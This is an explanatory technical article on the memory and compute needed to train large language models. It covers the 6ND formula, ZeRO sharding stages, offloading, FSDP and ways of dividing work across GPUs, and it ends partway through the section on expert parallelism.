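# Larger AI models, the systems that make them trainable, and the compute that future training runs will need

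## Model size, memory and compute: the basic quantities

Distributed training means training one neural network on many processors at once. Developers of large language models need it because such a model does not fit in the memory of any single processor, and training it on one would take decades or centuries. The processors are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or other accelerators for the same kind of arithmetic, and engineers often call them chips.

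To train a model on a cluster of chips, a developer needs enough memory to hold the model and enough computing power to finish the arithmetic within the available time and budget. Software techniques can ease both limits, but most ease one far more than the other.

### One training step

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The numbers it learns are called parameters. Nearly all of them are in large matrices, and running the model mostly means multiplying those matrices by the lists of numbers that represent the tokens.

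Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers to produce predictions and compute the loss, a single number that measures how wrong those predictions were. In the backward pass, the chips start from the loss and go through the layers in reverse order, computing a gradient for every parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed a little. An algorithm called the optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust all the parameters.

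The batch size is the number of tokens processed in one training step, and it can reach tens of millions. Reflection's language model Beam trained on 178.53 billion tokens in its first 3,547 steps, or about 50 million tokens a step (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). At that rate, its full 23.8 trillion training tokens would take roughly 473,000 steps.

### Why one chip cannot hold a large model

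Parameters take up a small part of the memory used in training. The 2023 guide *transformer math*, by the open research group EleutherAI, gives the usual count for Adam, the standard optimizer, when the chips calculate mainly with 16-bit numbers. Each parameter takes 2 bytes and its gradient another 2. The optimizer adds 12 bytes, 4 each for a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter, a running average of its gradient and a running average of the gradient's square. These 16 bytes per parameter are called the model states. Some counts are higher, such as the 20 bytes in Zhang (2026), *ZeRO-Style Data Parallelism (Fully-Sharded Data Parallelism)*, which includes a 32-bit copy of the gradients.

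At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters needs 160 GB for its model states during training. That is twice the memory of an 80 GB A100, a common training chip in the early 2020s. Running the trained model takes about 24 GB, by EleutherAI's rule of thumb of 2 bytes per parameter plus 20%.

Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the example of a model with 64 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, and a batch of four million tokens. Storing every activation would take about 84 TB. Developers avoid most of this by discarding activations and recomputing them during the backward pass, which takes at most one extra forward pass. Even so, according to Zhang, the largest model that 32 GB GPUs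 can train has about 1.2 billion parameters when every GPU keeps a full copy.

### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so one number describes its size. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, many layers contain parallel sub-networks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Its size is therefore given as both total parameters and active parameters, which are the ones used for a single token. Beam has 256 experts in each of 49 layers and uses eight per layer for each token. It has 501.3 billion total parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active.

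Experts that one token doesn't use still take up memory, because other tokens in the batch use them. The experts' gradients and optimizer values take up memory too. At 16 bytes per parameter, Beam's model states need about 8 TB, the total memory of a hundred 80 GB chips. A dense model with 23.4 billion parameters would need less than 0.4 TB.

### Counting the arithmetic

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication, and training compute is the total number of them in a run. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. For the kind of network behind nearly all language models, the transformer, a short formula gives the training compute:

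$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, including repeats. Beam, for example, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion distinct ones.

The 6 is the work that one token causes for one parameter. In the forward pass the parameter multiplies a number and the chip adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the backward pass at about twice the forward pass, and the reason is visible in a single layer. Suppose the layer computes $Y = XW$, with inputs $X$ and parameters $W$, and write $G$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $Y$. The backward pass then needs two matrix products, each as large as the original one:

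- $X^{T}G$, the gradient for the parameters, which goes to the optimizer;
- $GW^{T}$, the gradient for the inputs, which the layer below needs to continue the calculation.

Each costs 2 FLOP per parameter and token, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6.

The formula leaves out attention, the operation in which the model compares tokens with one another. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. For a model of typical proportions, How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of attention compute to all other compute as $T/8d$, where $T$ is the text length in tokens and $d$ is the width of the model. For a model about 8,000 wide, the two would be equal when training on texts of about 64,000 tokens. In Beam's main training run, the ratio was about 2%.

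Researchers also differ on which parameters to count in $N$. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding tables, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, but DeepMind's later Chinchilla study counted them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. Reflection leaves out the input table and counts the output one. For a model as large as Beam, the choice changes the result by only a few per cent.

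### From compute to training time

The same quantity also follows from the hardware:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{number of chips} \times \text{peak rate} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{time}$$

The peak rate is the manufacturer's figure for a given number format, for example 312 trillion FLOP/s for an A100 with 16-bit numbers. Utilization, or model FLOP utilization (MFU), is the share of that peak used for the model's own calculations. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for training and serving systems, defines it as the observed model FLOP/s divided by the combined peak FLOP/s of all the chips. Repeating a forward pass to save memory does not count, because the model itself does not require it, so a chip can be constantly busy and still have a low MFU. MFU also drops when a chip spends much of its time moving data between memory and processor, even though ordinary measures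 of GPU activity stay high, according to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026).

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs. Published figures are not strictly comparable because the formulas differ. For instance, the formula in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) includes attention, while Reflection's omits it.

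As an example of both formulas, training a dense model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. This ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a common rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, which divides a fixed compute budget between model size and data to minimize loss. A hundred chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a utilization of 40%, together deliver 4 × 10¹⁶ useful FLOP/s. They finish the run in 300,000 seconds, or about three and a half days, while a single chip would need nearly a year. The table varies the model and the data but keeps the cluster and its utilization the same.

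| Model | Training tokens | Model states (16 bytes per parameter) | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 10 billion | 200 billion | 160 GB | 1.2 × 10²² | 3.5 days |
| Dense, 10 billion | 400 billion | 160 GB | 2.4 × 10²² | 7 days |
| MoE, 100 billion total, 10 billion active | 200 billion | 1.6 TB | 1.2 × 10²² | 3.5 days |
| Dense, 100 billion | 200 billion | 1.6 TB | 1.2 × 10²³ | 35 days |

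The time for the MoE model is optimistic because its chips have to send tokens to the right experts and back, and that traffic can lower utilization.

Reflection published enough about Beam to apply both formulas to its training run. With 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, the first formula gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (Using total parameters instead of active ones would make the answer 21 times too high.) The hardware formula uses 6,144 chips, each with a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, at an average utilization of 18%. The run lasted 21.9 days, but only 77% of that time went into steps that the final model kept; the rest went to failures, restarts and other uses of the cluster. The product is 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within a tenth of the first figure. This agreement is better evidence that Reflection's figures are consistent than that the factor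 of 6 is correct, because Reflection used the same factor to calculate utilization.

Outsiders have only partial information about most closed models. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the same two routes, one through architecture and data and the other through hardware and time. The hardware route depends heavily on the assumed utilization. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended 30% for large language models. Anyone who knew only Beam's chips and calendar time, and assumed 30–50% utilization, would have overestimated its compute by a factor of two to four.

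### Four ways to divide the work

Developers combine four basic ways of spreading a training run over many chips.

- Data parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, its own copy of the model and its own share of the batch, and averages the gradients before each update.
- Tensor parallelism splits the individual matrices, so that several chips each compute a part of the same layer.
- Pipeline parallelism places successive blocks of layers on different chips, which pass activations forward and gradients back.
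- Expert parallelism places the experts of an MoE layer on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts.

Each type of parallelism makes the chips exchange different data at different times, so the best mix depends on the network connecting them. For example, Reflection kept Beam's tensor and expert parallelism inside single racks, where the links between chips are fastest.

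### Memory and compute as separate limits

The memory a run needs depends mainly on total parameters, while the compute depends mainly on active parameters and tokens. In the table, doubling the tokens doubles the training time but does not change the size of the model states. Replacing the dense 10-billion-parameter model with the MoE model makes the model states ten times larger but requires the same compute.

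A technique can therefore relax the memory limit without relaxing the compute limit, or the reverse. ZeRO, a family of sharding methods, stores each part of the model states on only one chip instead of copying everything to all of them. This lets a much larger model fit on the same cluster, but doesn't reduce the $6ND$ of compute needed to train that model. Plain data parallelism adds computing power with each chip but doesn't increase the largest model that fits, because each chip still has to hold all of it. While preparing Beam, Reflection's engineers cut the time per step by 10% by replacing one small routine that was blocking communication between chips, but this didn't make room for a bigger model. Recomputing activations saves memory but adds computation.

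The separation is not perfect. Sharding adds communication, which can lower utilization, and spare memory lets developers skip recomputation, as Reflection did in Beam's main training run. In practice, memory still comes first. In an interview for Latent Space's *The Mathematics of Training LLMs*, Quentin Anthony of EleutherAI advised developers to find the smallest number of GPUs that holds one copy of the model, work out how long training would take on them, and add more copies only if that is too long. He warned that more GPUs also mean more breakdowns, and that people who double their cluster to halve the time can end up taking three times as long.

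Different kinds of evidence about large training runs support different conclusions. Memory accounting can show that a model will not fit on a cluster, but it does not measure training speed. Systems benchmarks do, though their results hold only for the models, chips and software tested. Scaling experiments relate loss to parameters, data and compute, and anything beyond the largest model tested is extrapolation. A developer's training report proves that a run of a certain size worked, but it seldom isolates the effect of one technique, and the developer chooses what to publish. Historical records can show how fast models and compute grew, but much less about why. Theoretical models give upper limits that are as reliable as their assumptions about chips and networks. Forecasts add assumptions about money, power and chip supply, and only later runs can test them.

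## How sharding memory raises the size of model a cluster can hold

Plain data parallelism wastes memory, because a cluster of 64 GPUs stores the same model states 64 times. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) described a way for the GPUs to divide the model states among themselves and still do the same training. Microsoft researchers developed ZeRO, short for Zero Redundancy Optimizer, and the company released it in its open-source library DeepSpeed.

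### Where the 16 bytes come from

The usual count of 16 bytes per parameter comes from training with both 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. GPUs multiply 16-bit numbers much faster than 32-bit ones, so the forward and backward passes use 16-bit parameters and produce 16-bit gradients. But an update is often so small that rounding the parameter to 16 bits would erase it. The optimizer therefore applies the update to its 32-bit copy of the parameter and rounds the result to 16 bits for the next step.

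Adam's two running averages are also 32-bit numbers. The average of the gradient, called momentum, smooths out differences between batches, and the average of the squared gradient, called variance, gives each parameter its own step size. For a model with $\Psi$ parameters, the total in bytes is

$$2\Psi + 2\Psi + (4 + 4 + 4)\Psi = 16\Psi$$

OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, takes up only 3 GB as a set of 16-bit parameters, but its model states need 24 GB.

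ZeRO relies on the fact that GPUs don't use all of this memory at once. They use the optimizer's share, which is three quarters of the total, only at the end of a step, and they use a layer's parameters only while that layer is running.

### Three stages of sharding

In plain data parallelism, the GPUs average their gradients in two operations. In the first, a reduce-scatter, each GPU collects all the GPUs' gradients for one slice of the parameters and averages them. In the second, an all-gather, the GPUs share the averaged slices so that each GPU has all of them. Each operation moves about $\Psi$ numbers into and out of every GPU, so a training step moves about $2\Psi$ each way.

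ZeRO has three stages, each of which includes the one before. Let $N$ be the number of GPUs that share the work.

- Stage 1 shards the optimizer values. Each GPU keeps them for only $1/N$ of the parameters and updates only those parameters. An all-gather then gives every GPU the new 16-bit values.
- Stage 2 also shards the gradients. As soon as the backward pass has finished with a layer, the GPUs send its gradients to the GPU that will update the corresponding parameters. That GPU averages them, and the others free the memory.
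- Stage 3 also shards the 16-bit parameters. Just before a layer runs, every GPU receives the parameters it lacks from the others, and it deletes them again when the layer has finished.

Stages 1 and 2 need no more communication than plain data parallelism, because an all-gather of updated parameters replaces the all-gather of gradients. In stage 3, the GPUs gather the parameters once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. These two gathers and the reduce-scatter of gradients bring the total communication volume to $3\Psi$.

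| Method | Bytes per GPU | Numbers moved per GPU and step | 7.5 billion parameters, 64 GPUs | 1 trillion parameters, 1,024 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | $16\Psi$ | $2\Psi$ | 120 GB | 16,000 GB |
| Stage 1 | $4\Psi + 12\Psi/N$ | $2\Psi$ | 31.4 GB | 4,012 GB |
| Stage 2 | $2\Psi + 14\Psi/N$ | $2\Psi$ | 16.6 GB | 2,014 GB |
| Stage 3 | $16\Psi/N$ | $3\Psi$ | 1.9 GB | 15.6 GB |

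For the model with 7.5 billion parameters, stage 1 keeps 4 × 7.5 = 30 GB on every GPU and splits the other 90 GB across 64 GPUs, which adds 1.4 GB to each. Stage 2 keeps 15 GB on every GPU and splits the other 105 GB. Stage 3 splits all 120 GB.

In the first two stages, adding GPUs cannot reduce the memory needed on each one below a fixed number of bytes per parameter. Stage 2 always leaves 2 bytes per parameter on each GPU, so 32 GB GPUs cannot hold more than 16 billion parameters without another technique. In stage 3, the largest model that fits grows in proportion to the number of GPUs. A trillion parameters need 16 TB of model states, or 15.6 GB on each of 1,024 GPUs, which is about half the memory of a 32 GB V100, Nvidia's main training chip at the time.

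This sharding increases traffic by 50%. With 16-bit numbers, each GPU in the smaller example would send and receive about 45 GB per step instead of 30 GB. The added time depends on the network and the batch size. Traffic per step is the same however many tokens a GPU processes, but the arithmetic grows with the number of tokens. Communication that would take up most of a step with a small batch can therefore be hidden behind the arithmetic of a large one.

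### Activations and other memory

Sharding the model states does not reduce the memory used by activations, which depends on the batch size, the length of the texts and the shape of the model. For GPT-2 with a batch of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated that activations take up about 60 GB, more than twice as much as the model states.

The usual remedy is activation checkpointing, which recomputes activations during the backward pass. (These checkpoints are unrelated to the saved copies of a model from which developers restart a run.) A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, and the GPU typically saves only the input to each block. When the backward pass reaches a block, the GPU reruns the block from that input. For GPT-2, this reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB. The extra forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6, which increases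 the arithmetic by a third.

Checkpointing has limits too. In a follow-up to the first paper, Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues (2021), in *ZeRO-Infinity*, give the size of the saved inputs in bytes as

$$2 \times b \times s \times h \times l / c$$

where $b$ is the number of texts, $s$ their length in tokens, $h$ the width of the model, $l$ the number of blocks and $c$ the number of blocks between checkpoints. A model with 100 billion parameters might have 125 blocks, each 8,192 wide. With 32 texts of 1,024 tokens and one checkpoint per block, the saved inputs alone take 67 GB.

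Tensor parallelism makes this worse, because GPUs that share a layer each need the layer's whole input, so they all save the same checkpoints. The ZeRO software lets each GPU save one part and gather the whole input when the backward pass needs it. According to the first paper, this adds less than 10% to the traffic of tensor parallelism. In the paper's tests, with 16 GPUs sharing each layer and stage 1 switched on, dividing the checkpoints raised the largest trainable model from 40 billion to 60 billion parameters. Switching to stage 2 raised it to 140 billion, and moving the checkpoints to CPU memory added another 10 billion.

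Temporary buffers and fragmentation also take up memory, beyond what model states and activations use. Communication libraries often copy all the gradients into one large buffer, which can take 12 GB for a model with 3 billion parameters. ZeRO uses a fixed-size buffer instead. Memory fragments as short-lived and long-lived data alternate, until no free stretch is long enough for the next request. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw runs fail with more than 30% of the memory still free. To reduce fragmentation, ZeRO copies long-lived data into blocks that it sets aside in advance.

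### What the first ZeRO tests measured

The memory formulas give upper limits, and the paper compares some of them with real runs. On 64 V100s, the formula for stage 1 allows 7.6 billion parameters, and the largest model that ran had 6.2 billion. For plain data parallelism, the figures were 2 billion and 1.3 billion. The paper describes the stage 1 results as matching theory, though the measured size is 18% lower, presumably because activations, buffers and fragmentation use the remaining memory. The comparison continues up to 1,024 GPUs, where the formula gives 122 billion and the measured size is 100 billion. But the paper says elsewhere that only 400 GPUs were available, and it doesn't explain how the entries above that number were obtained, so the result at 64 GPUs is safer evidence.

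The speed tests used 400 V100s and combined ZeRO with the tensor parallelism of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training library, to run models with up to 170 billion parameters. With a 100-billion-parameter model, the cluster reached about 38 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) per GPU, roughly 30% of the chip's peak, and over 15,000 TFLOP/s in total. Without tensor parallelism, ZeRO could train a 13-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, compared with 1.4 billion for plain data parallelism. This was useful to researchers who did not want to rewrite their models for tensor parallelism.

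All these tests used stages 1 and 2 only. The trillion-parameter figure was calculated rather than tested, because it depends on stage 3, which Microsoft planned to add to the software later. The speed tests ran large models just long enough to time them. The largest model that Microsoft had trained in full with ZeRO was Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters, a tenth of the largest size in the speed tests. Its training took 300,000 steps and ran at 41.4 TFLOP/s per GPU.

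In one experiment, increasing the number of GPUs for a 60-billion-parameter model from 64 to 400 raised the total training speed by a larger factor than the number of GPUs. With more GPUs, each one held a smaller shard of the model and had memory for more text, so it spent more of its time on arithmetic. The batch grew from 64 to 1,600 texts per step. This extra speedup ends when the GPUs already spend nearly all their time on arithmetic, or when the batch passes the critical batch size, beyond which more data per update brings little benefit.

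### The tenfold speed-up

The paper's most striking claim is a speed-up of up to ten times over the best existing method, for which the authors took Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism without ZeRO. In the appendix they list the settings behind this comparison. For the model with 100 billion parameters they were:

| Setting | With ZeRO | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 400 | 384 |
| GPUs sharing each layer | 16 | 128 |
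| Texts per step for each such group | 32 | 2 |
| Texts per step in total | 800 | 6 |

The baseline processed one text per 64 GPUs in each step, while ZeRO processed two texts per GPU. With so little text, the baseline's GPUs did far less arithmetic between exchanges of data. The exchanges were also slower, because each server in this cluster had 16 GPUs and the baseline had to spread every layer over eight servers. A link's bandwidth was 300 GB/s within a server but only 12.5 GB/s between servers.

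Rajbhandari and colleagues argue that using fewer GPUs favoured the baseline, because communication is faster among fewer GPUs. At 170 billion parameters, for example, the baseline ran on 256 GPUs as a single group and had no gradients to average. They also compared speed per GPU, so the baseline's smaller number of GPUs did not put it at a disadvantage. Both points are correct, but neither addresses the difference in batch size, a factor of 133 at 100 billion parameters.

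However, both advantages are real effects of sharding, because ZeRO frees the memory that makes larger batches possible and lets each layer stay inside one server. The tenfold figure is therefore a fair measure of how badly tensor parallelism works when developers stretch it across servers to make a model fit, but a poor estimate of what sharding adds to a well-designed system. The second paper contains a better test of that. On 512 V100s, Rajbhandari and colleagues compared an extended version of stage 3 with a combination of data, tensor and pipeline parallelism on a 500-billion-parameter model, and the two were almost equally fast.

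### Offloading to CPU memory and disk

GPU memory is fast but small. A DGX-2, the Nvidia server in these experiments, has 0.5 TB of memory on its 16 GPUs, 1.5 TB of CPU memory and 28 TB on solid-state disks. Offloading means keeping model states or activations in CPU memory or on the disks and copying them to the GPU when they are needed.

The difficulty is bandwidth. A V100 reads its own memory at 600 to 900 GB/s, but a single GPU gets data from CPU memory or disk at only about 12 GB/s. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate the effect with a simple formula. If a GPU performs $a$ operations for each byte it fetches, at bandwidth $B$, and could otherwise compute at speed $P$, then

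$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{aB}{aB + P}$$

For parameters and gradients, $a$ equals the number of tokens each GPU processes per step. With checkpointing, each token requires 8 FLOP per parameter. Each step moves the parameters three times and the gradients once, at 2 bytes each, for a total of 8 bytes per parameter. Dividing the FLOP by the bytes therefore leaves the number of tokens. A V100 can reach about 70 TFLOP/s in practice. With 1,024 tokens per GPU, a bandwidth of 70 GB/s gives an efficiency of about 50%, and 12 GB/s gives only 15%. The formula assumes that the GPU waits for its data, so a system that fetches data during the arithmetic can be more efficient.

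ZeRO-Infinity, the system in the second paper, raises the available bandwidth by using every GPU's link at once. In the earlier design, a single GPU fetched each layer over its own link and sent it to the others. ZeRO-Infinity splits every layer among all the GPUs, so each fetches a small piece and they then exchange pieces over the faster network between them. Within one server, this raises the bandwidth from 12 GB/s to about 48 GB/s for CPU memory and 25 GB/s for disk, and the bandwidth keeps growing with the number of servers. While the GPUs compute one layer, the system also assembles the next, copies pieces of the second layer ahead from CPU memory, and reads pieces of the third layer ahead from disk.

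On one server with 16 GPUs, plain data parallelism could hold a model of at most 1.4 billion parameters. Stage 2, with optimizer values and gradients in CPU memory, raised the limit to 13 billion. Moving the parameters to CPU memory as well raised it to almost 100 billion, and using the disks raised it to a trillion. On 32 servers with 512 GPUs, ZeRO-Infinity held 32 trillion parameters, about 50 times as many as the combination of data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. Microsoft Research's announcement, *ZeRO-Infinity and DeepSpeed* (2021), lists the 32 trillion as measured and sizes over a hundred trillion as projections.

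The published speeds cover models of up to 20 trillion parameters. They peak at 49 TFLOP/s per GPU and fall to 43 at 10 trillion parameters and 34 at 20 trillion. Speed fell because CPU memory had so little room left for activation checkpoints that each GPU could process barely more than one text per step. The disks did not cause the slowdown.

Rajbhandari and colleagues concluded that GPU memory no longer restricts model size, but that training models with tens of trillions of parameters in a reasonable time would need far more compute. At the cluster's top sustained rate of about 25,000 TFLOP/s, training the 32-trillion-parameter model on just 300 billion tokens would take more than 70 years. Offloading is more practical for adapting an existing large model to a new task, which takes much less data, and the researchers recommend it for that purpose to groups with a single server.

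### FSDP, the common form today

Most developers now encounter stage 3 as Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), which is part of PyTorch, the most widely used framework for neural networks. *PyTorch FSDP* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) credits ZeRO with the idea. FSDP divides a model into units, usually of one or a few layers, and the GPUs assemble one unit at a time. Each GPU's peak memory for the model states is therefore its own shard plus the largest complete unit. The formula $16\Psi/N$ omits the memory for that unit.

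Zhao and colleagues also explain that gathering parameters can slow training less than it might seem, because the GPUs can fetch the next unit's parameters while they are still working on the current unit. Those parameters already exist, whereas in tensor parallelism the GPUs exchange activations, which do not exist until the previous calculation has finished, so the GPUs often have to wait.

Users can choose how far to shard. With a sharding factor of 8 on 64 GPUs, each group of eight holds one copy of the model states, and the eight groups average their gradients. The 7.5-billion-parameter model would need 15 GB per GPU instead of 1.9 GB, but the GPUs would gather parameters only from their own group, over the fast links inside a server. In the current version, documented in PyTorch's *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024), GPUs can also keep a unit's parameters after the forward pass,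 which uses more memory but avoids the second all-gather.

Zhao and colleagues tested FSDP on up to 512 A100s. For small models it was about as fast as plain data parallelism, and for larger ones total speed grew almost in proportion to the number of GPUs. In separate tests with a trillion-parameter dense model, PyTorch reached 84 TFLOP/s per A100, or 27% of the chip's peak.

Full sharding becomes less efficient on very large clusters. According to *TorchTitan* (2024), which describes a PyTorch system for training language models, FSDP is often enough on up to about 512 GPUs. Beyond that, the delay in each exchange between GPUs grows in proportion to their number, and developers add tensor or pipeline parallelism.

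Sharding also adds smaller overheads. *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, GPUs spent 6.4% of each step rearranging data, because FSDP stores parameters in one order and sends them in another. The paper's replacement shortened the step by up to 27.1% across three models on 64 GPUs. The overhead it removed depends on the number of total parameters divided by the product of active parameters and tokens per GPU. For Llama, doubling the tokens per GPU from 16,000 to 32,000 cut the saving from 6.1% to 3.1% of the step. An MoE model would benefit more, since the GPUs must move all its parameters but compute with only a few of them for each token.

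### A variant for slower networks

Stage 3 suits clusters with fast links between servers. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, has slower links. Each of its servers contains four AMD chips, and each chip consists of two processors with 64 GB of memory each. The two processors on a chip exchange data at 200 GB/s, but different chips in a server exchange data at only 50 to 100 GB/s. All eight processors in a server share 100 GB/s of bandwidth to other servers.

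*Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (Xu, Shafi and colleagues, 2025) fitted the sharding to these three levels. It split the parameters between the two halves of a chip, the gradients among the eight processors of a server, and the optimizer values across the whole cluster, so that the data exchanged most often travels the shortest distance. It also compressed the parameters to 8 bits and the gradients to 4 bits before sending them. With a 20-billion-parameter model on 384 processors, each processor did up to 2.4 times as much arithmetic per second as with stage 3, and 1.7 times as much as with ZeRO++, an earlier low-traffic version of ZeRO. In runs of up to 14 billion tokens, which is short for a language model, the loss followed a similar curve to stage 3.

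The method gives up some of the memory that sharding had saved. Each processor holds half the parameters in 16-bit form, half of a compressed 8-bit copy and an eighth of the gradients. That comes to 1.75 bytes per parameter on every processor, regardless of the size of the cluster, so a model of about 36 billion parameters would fill 64 GB. Xu and colleagues give the same limit. Stage 3 could hold much larger models on this machine, though it would run more slowly. Xu and colleagues have not tested their method on any other machine.

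### Holding a model and finishing its training

ZeRO could in principle fit a trillion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs, but Rajbhandari and colleagues didn't think anyone could train it there in an acceptable time. The first ZeRO paper calls this problem the "compute power gap" and estimates its size from BERT-Large, a language model with 330 million parameters that Nvidia had trained in 67 minutes on 1,024 GPUs. A trillion-parameter model is about 3,000 times larger and needs about 3,000 times as much arithmetic for the same data. At the same efficiency, training it on the same cluster would take 3,000 × 67 minutes, or about 140 days. Rajbhandari and colleagues expected the real figure to exceed a year, because larger models usually train on more data and longer texts.

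The gap widens as models grow. A dense model with 10 trillion parameters has 160 TB of model states. Stage 3 would split these across 16,000 GPUs at 10 GB each, an eighth of the memory of an 80 GB GPU. But training the model on 20 tokens per parameter would take almost 60 years if each GPU delivered 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s. Finishing within three months would take more than 200 times as many GPUs, each holding less than 50 MB of the model states. A cluster with enough computing power for a frontier run will therefore nearly always have enough memory for the model states.

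The 10 GB leaves out several other uses of memory. A model of this size might be about 64,000 wide, and Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate that the parameters and gradients of its largest single matrix would then take 64 GB. Their formula for checkpoints adds 26 GB for a single text of 1,024 tokens if the model has 195 blocks. That brings the total to about 100 GB, before any buffers or recomputed activations. Engineers would have to process the large matrix in pieces or divide it among GPUs. Batch size is another problem. If each of 16,000 GPUs worked on its own text of 8,192 tokens, one step would use 131 million tokens, more than twice as many as a step of Beam's training. To keep the batch smaller, several GPUs have to share the work on one text, which sharding alone does not allow.

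Even an MoE model's states take up little memory per chip when sharded across a large cluster. Beam's 8 TB would come to 1.3 GB on each of Reflection's 6,144 chips.

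## Benchmarks of ways to divide the computation

When a cluster has enough memory for a model, training speed depends largely on how the GPUs divide the arithmetic. Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism split the work of computing the model among GPUs, with an overhead that depends on the speed of the links between them. Sharding only the model states leaves every GPU computing all the layers for its own texts.

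*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) describes a typical case, an Amazon server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Each GPU can send about 900 GB/s to the others in its server, but only 50 GB/s to GPUs in other servers.

### Tensor parallelism

A transformer block consists of an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the feed-forward part, the GPU multiplies the input $X$ by a matrix $A$, applies a simple function $f$ to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $B$. Two GPUs can share this work if each takes half the columns of $A$ and the matching half of the rows of $B$:

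$$f(XA)B = f(XA_1)B_1 + f(XA_2)B_2$$

Each GPU can compute one term on its own, because $f$ acts on every number separately. The GPUs then add the terms in an all-reduce, an exchange that gives each GPU the sum. Attention splits in a similar way, since it consists of several calculations that run in parallel. Each block therefore needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

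A dense model with 64 blocks, each 8,192 wide, has about 50 billion parameters. If eight B200s share every block, a text of 4,096 tokens needs 256 all-reduces, each of which adds 67 MB of 16-bit activations. Each GPU sends 1.75 times that amount per all-reduce, or about 30 GB in total. Inside a server this takes 0.03 seconds, compared with about 0.18 seconds for the arithmetic at 40% utilization. Between servers it would take 0.6 seconds, and the GPUs could do little other work during that time. Developers therefore tend to keep tensor parallelism inside one server, or inside one rack if fast links connect the whole rack.

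### Pipeline parallelism

In a pipeline, the consecutive blocks on one GPU or group of GPUs form a stage. In the same example, a stage sends 67 MB of activations to the next stage and receives 67 MB of gradients back. Each transfer takes just over a millisecond, even between servers. Pipelines are therefore a good way to divide a model across servers, but they leave GPUs idle at the start and end of every training step.

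To keep the stages busy, the software cuts the batch into micro-batches and sends them through one after another. Suppose the pipeline has $p$ stages and $m$ micro-batches, and a stage takes time $t_f$ for the forward pass of one micro-batch and $t_b$ for the backward pass. The last stage cannot start until the first micro-batch has gone through the other $p-1$ stages, which takes $(p-1)t_f$. When the last stage has finished, the final gradients still have to travel back through $p-1$ stages, which takes $(p-1)t_b$. Each stage works for $m(t_f+t_b)$, so the whole step takes $(m+p-1)(t_f+t_b)$, and

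$$\text{idle share} = \frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

With 8 stages and 32 micro-batches, each stage works for 32 units of time and is idle for 7, or 18% of the step. With only 8 micro-batches, it is idle for 47% of the step. Adding micro-batches reduces idle time but requires either a larger batch, which the critical batch size limits, or smaller micro-batches, which use the GPUs less efficiently.

Interleaving, another remedy, gives each GPU several short runs of blocks from different parts of the model instead of one long run, so the first micro-batch reaches the last GPU sooner. With $v$ runs per GPU, the idle time shrinks by a factor of $v$. Four runs would reduce the 18% in the example to about 5% but require four times as many messages.

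### Expert parallelism

An MoE layer with its experts on different GPUs works in four steps:

1. The router scores the experts for each token and picks the best few.
2. Each GPU sends its tokens' activations to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts.
3. Those GPUs run their experts on the tokens they have received.
4. The results return to the original GPUs, which add them up, weighted by the router's scores.

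Steps 2 and 4 are all-to-all exchanges, in which every GPU may send data to every other GPU. If each GPU has $T$ tokens of width $h$, each token goes to $K$ experts, and $P$ GPUs share the experts evenly, then each GPU sends about $TKh(P-1)/P$ numbers per exchange.

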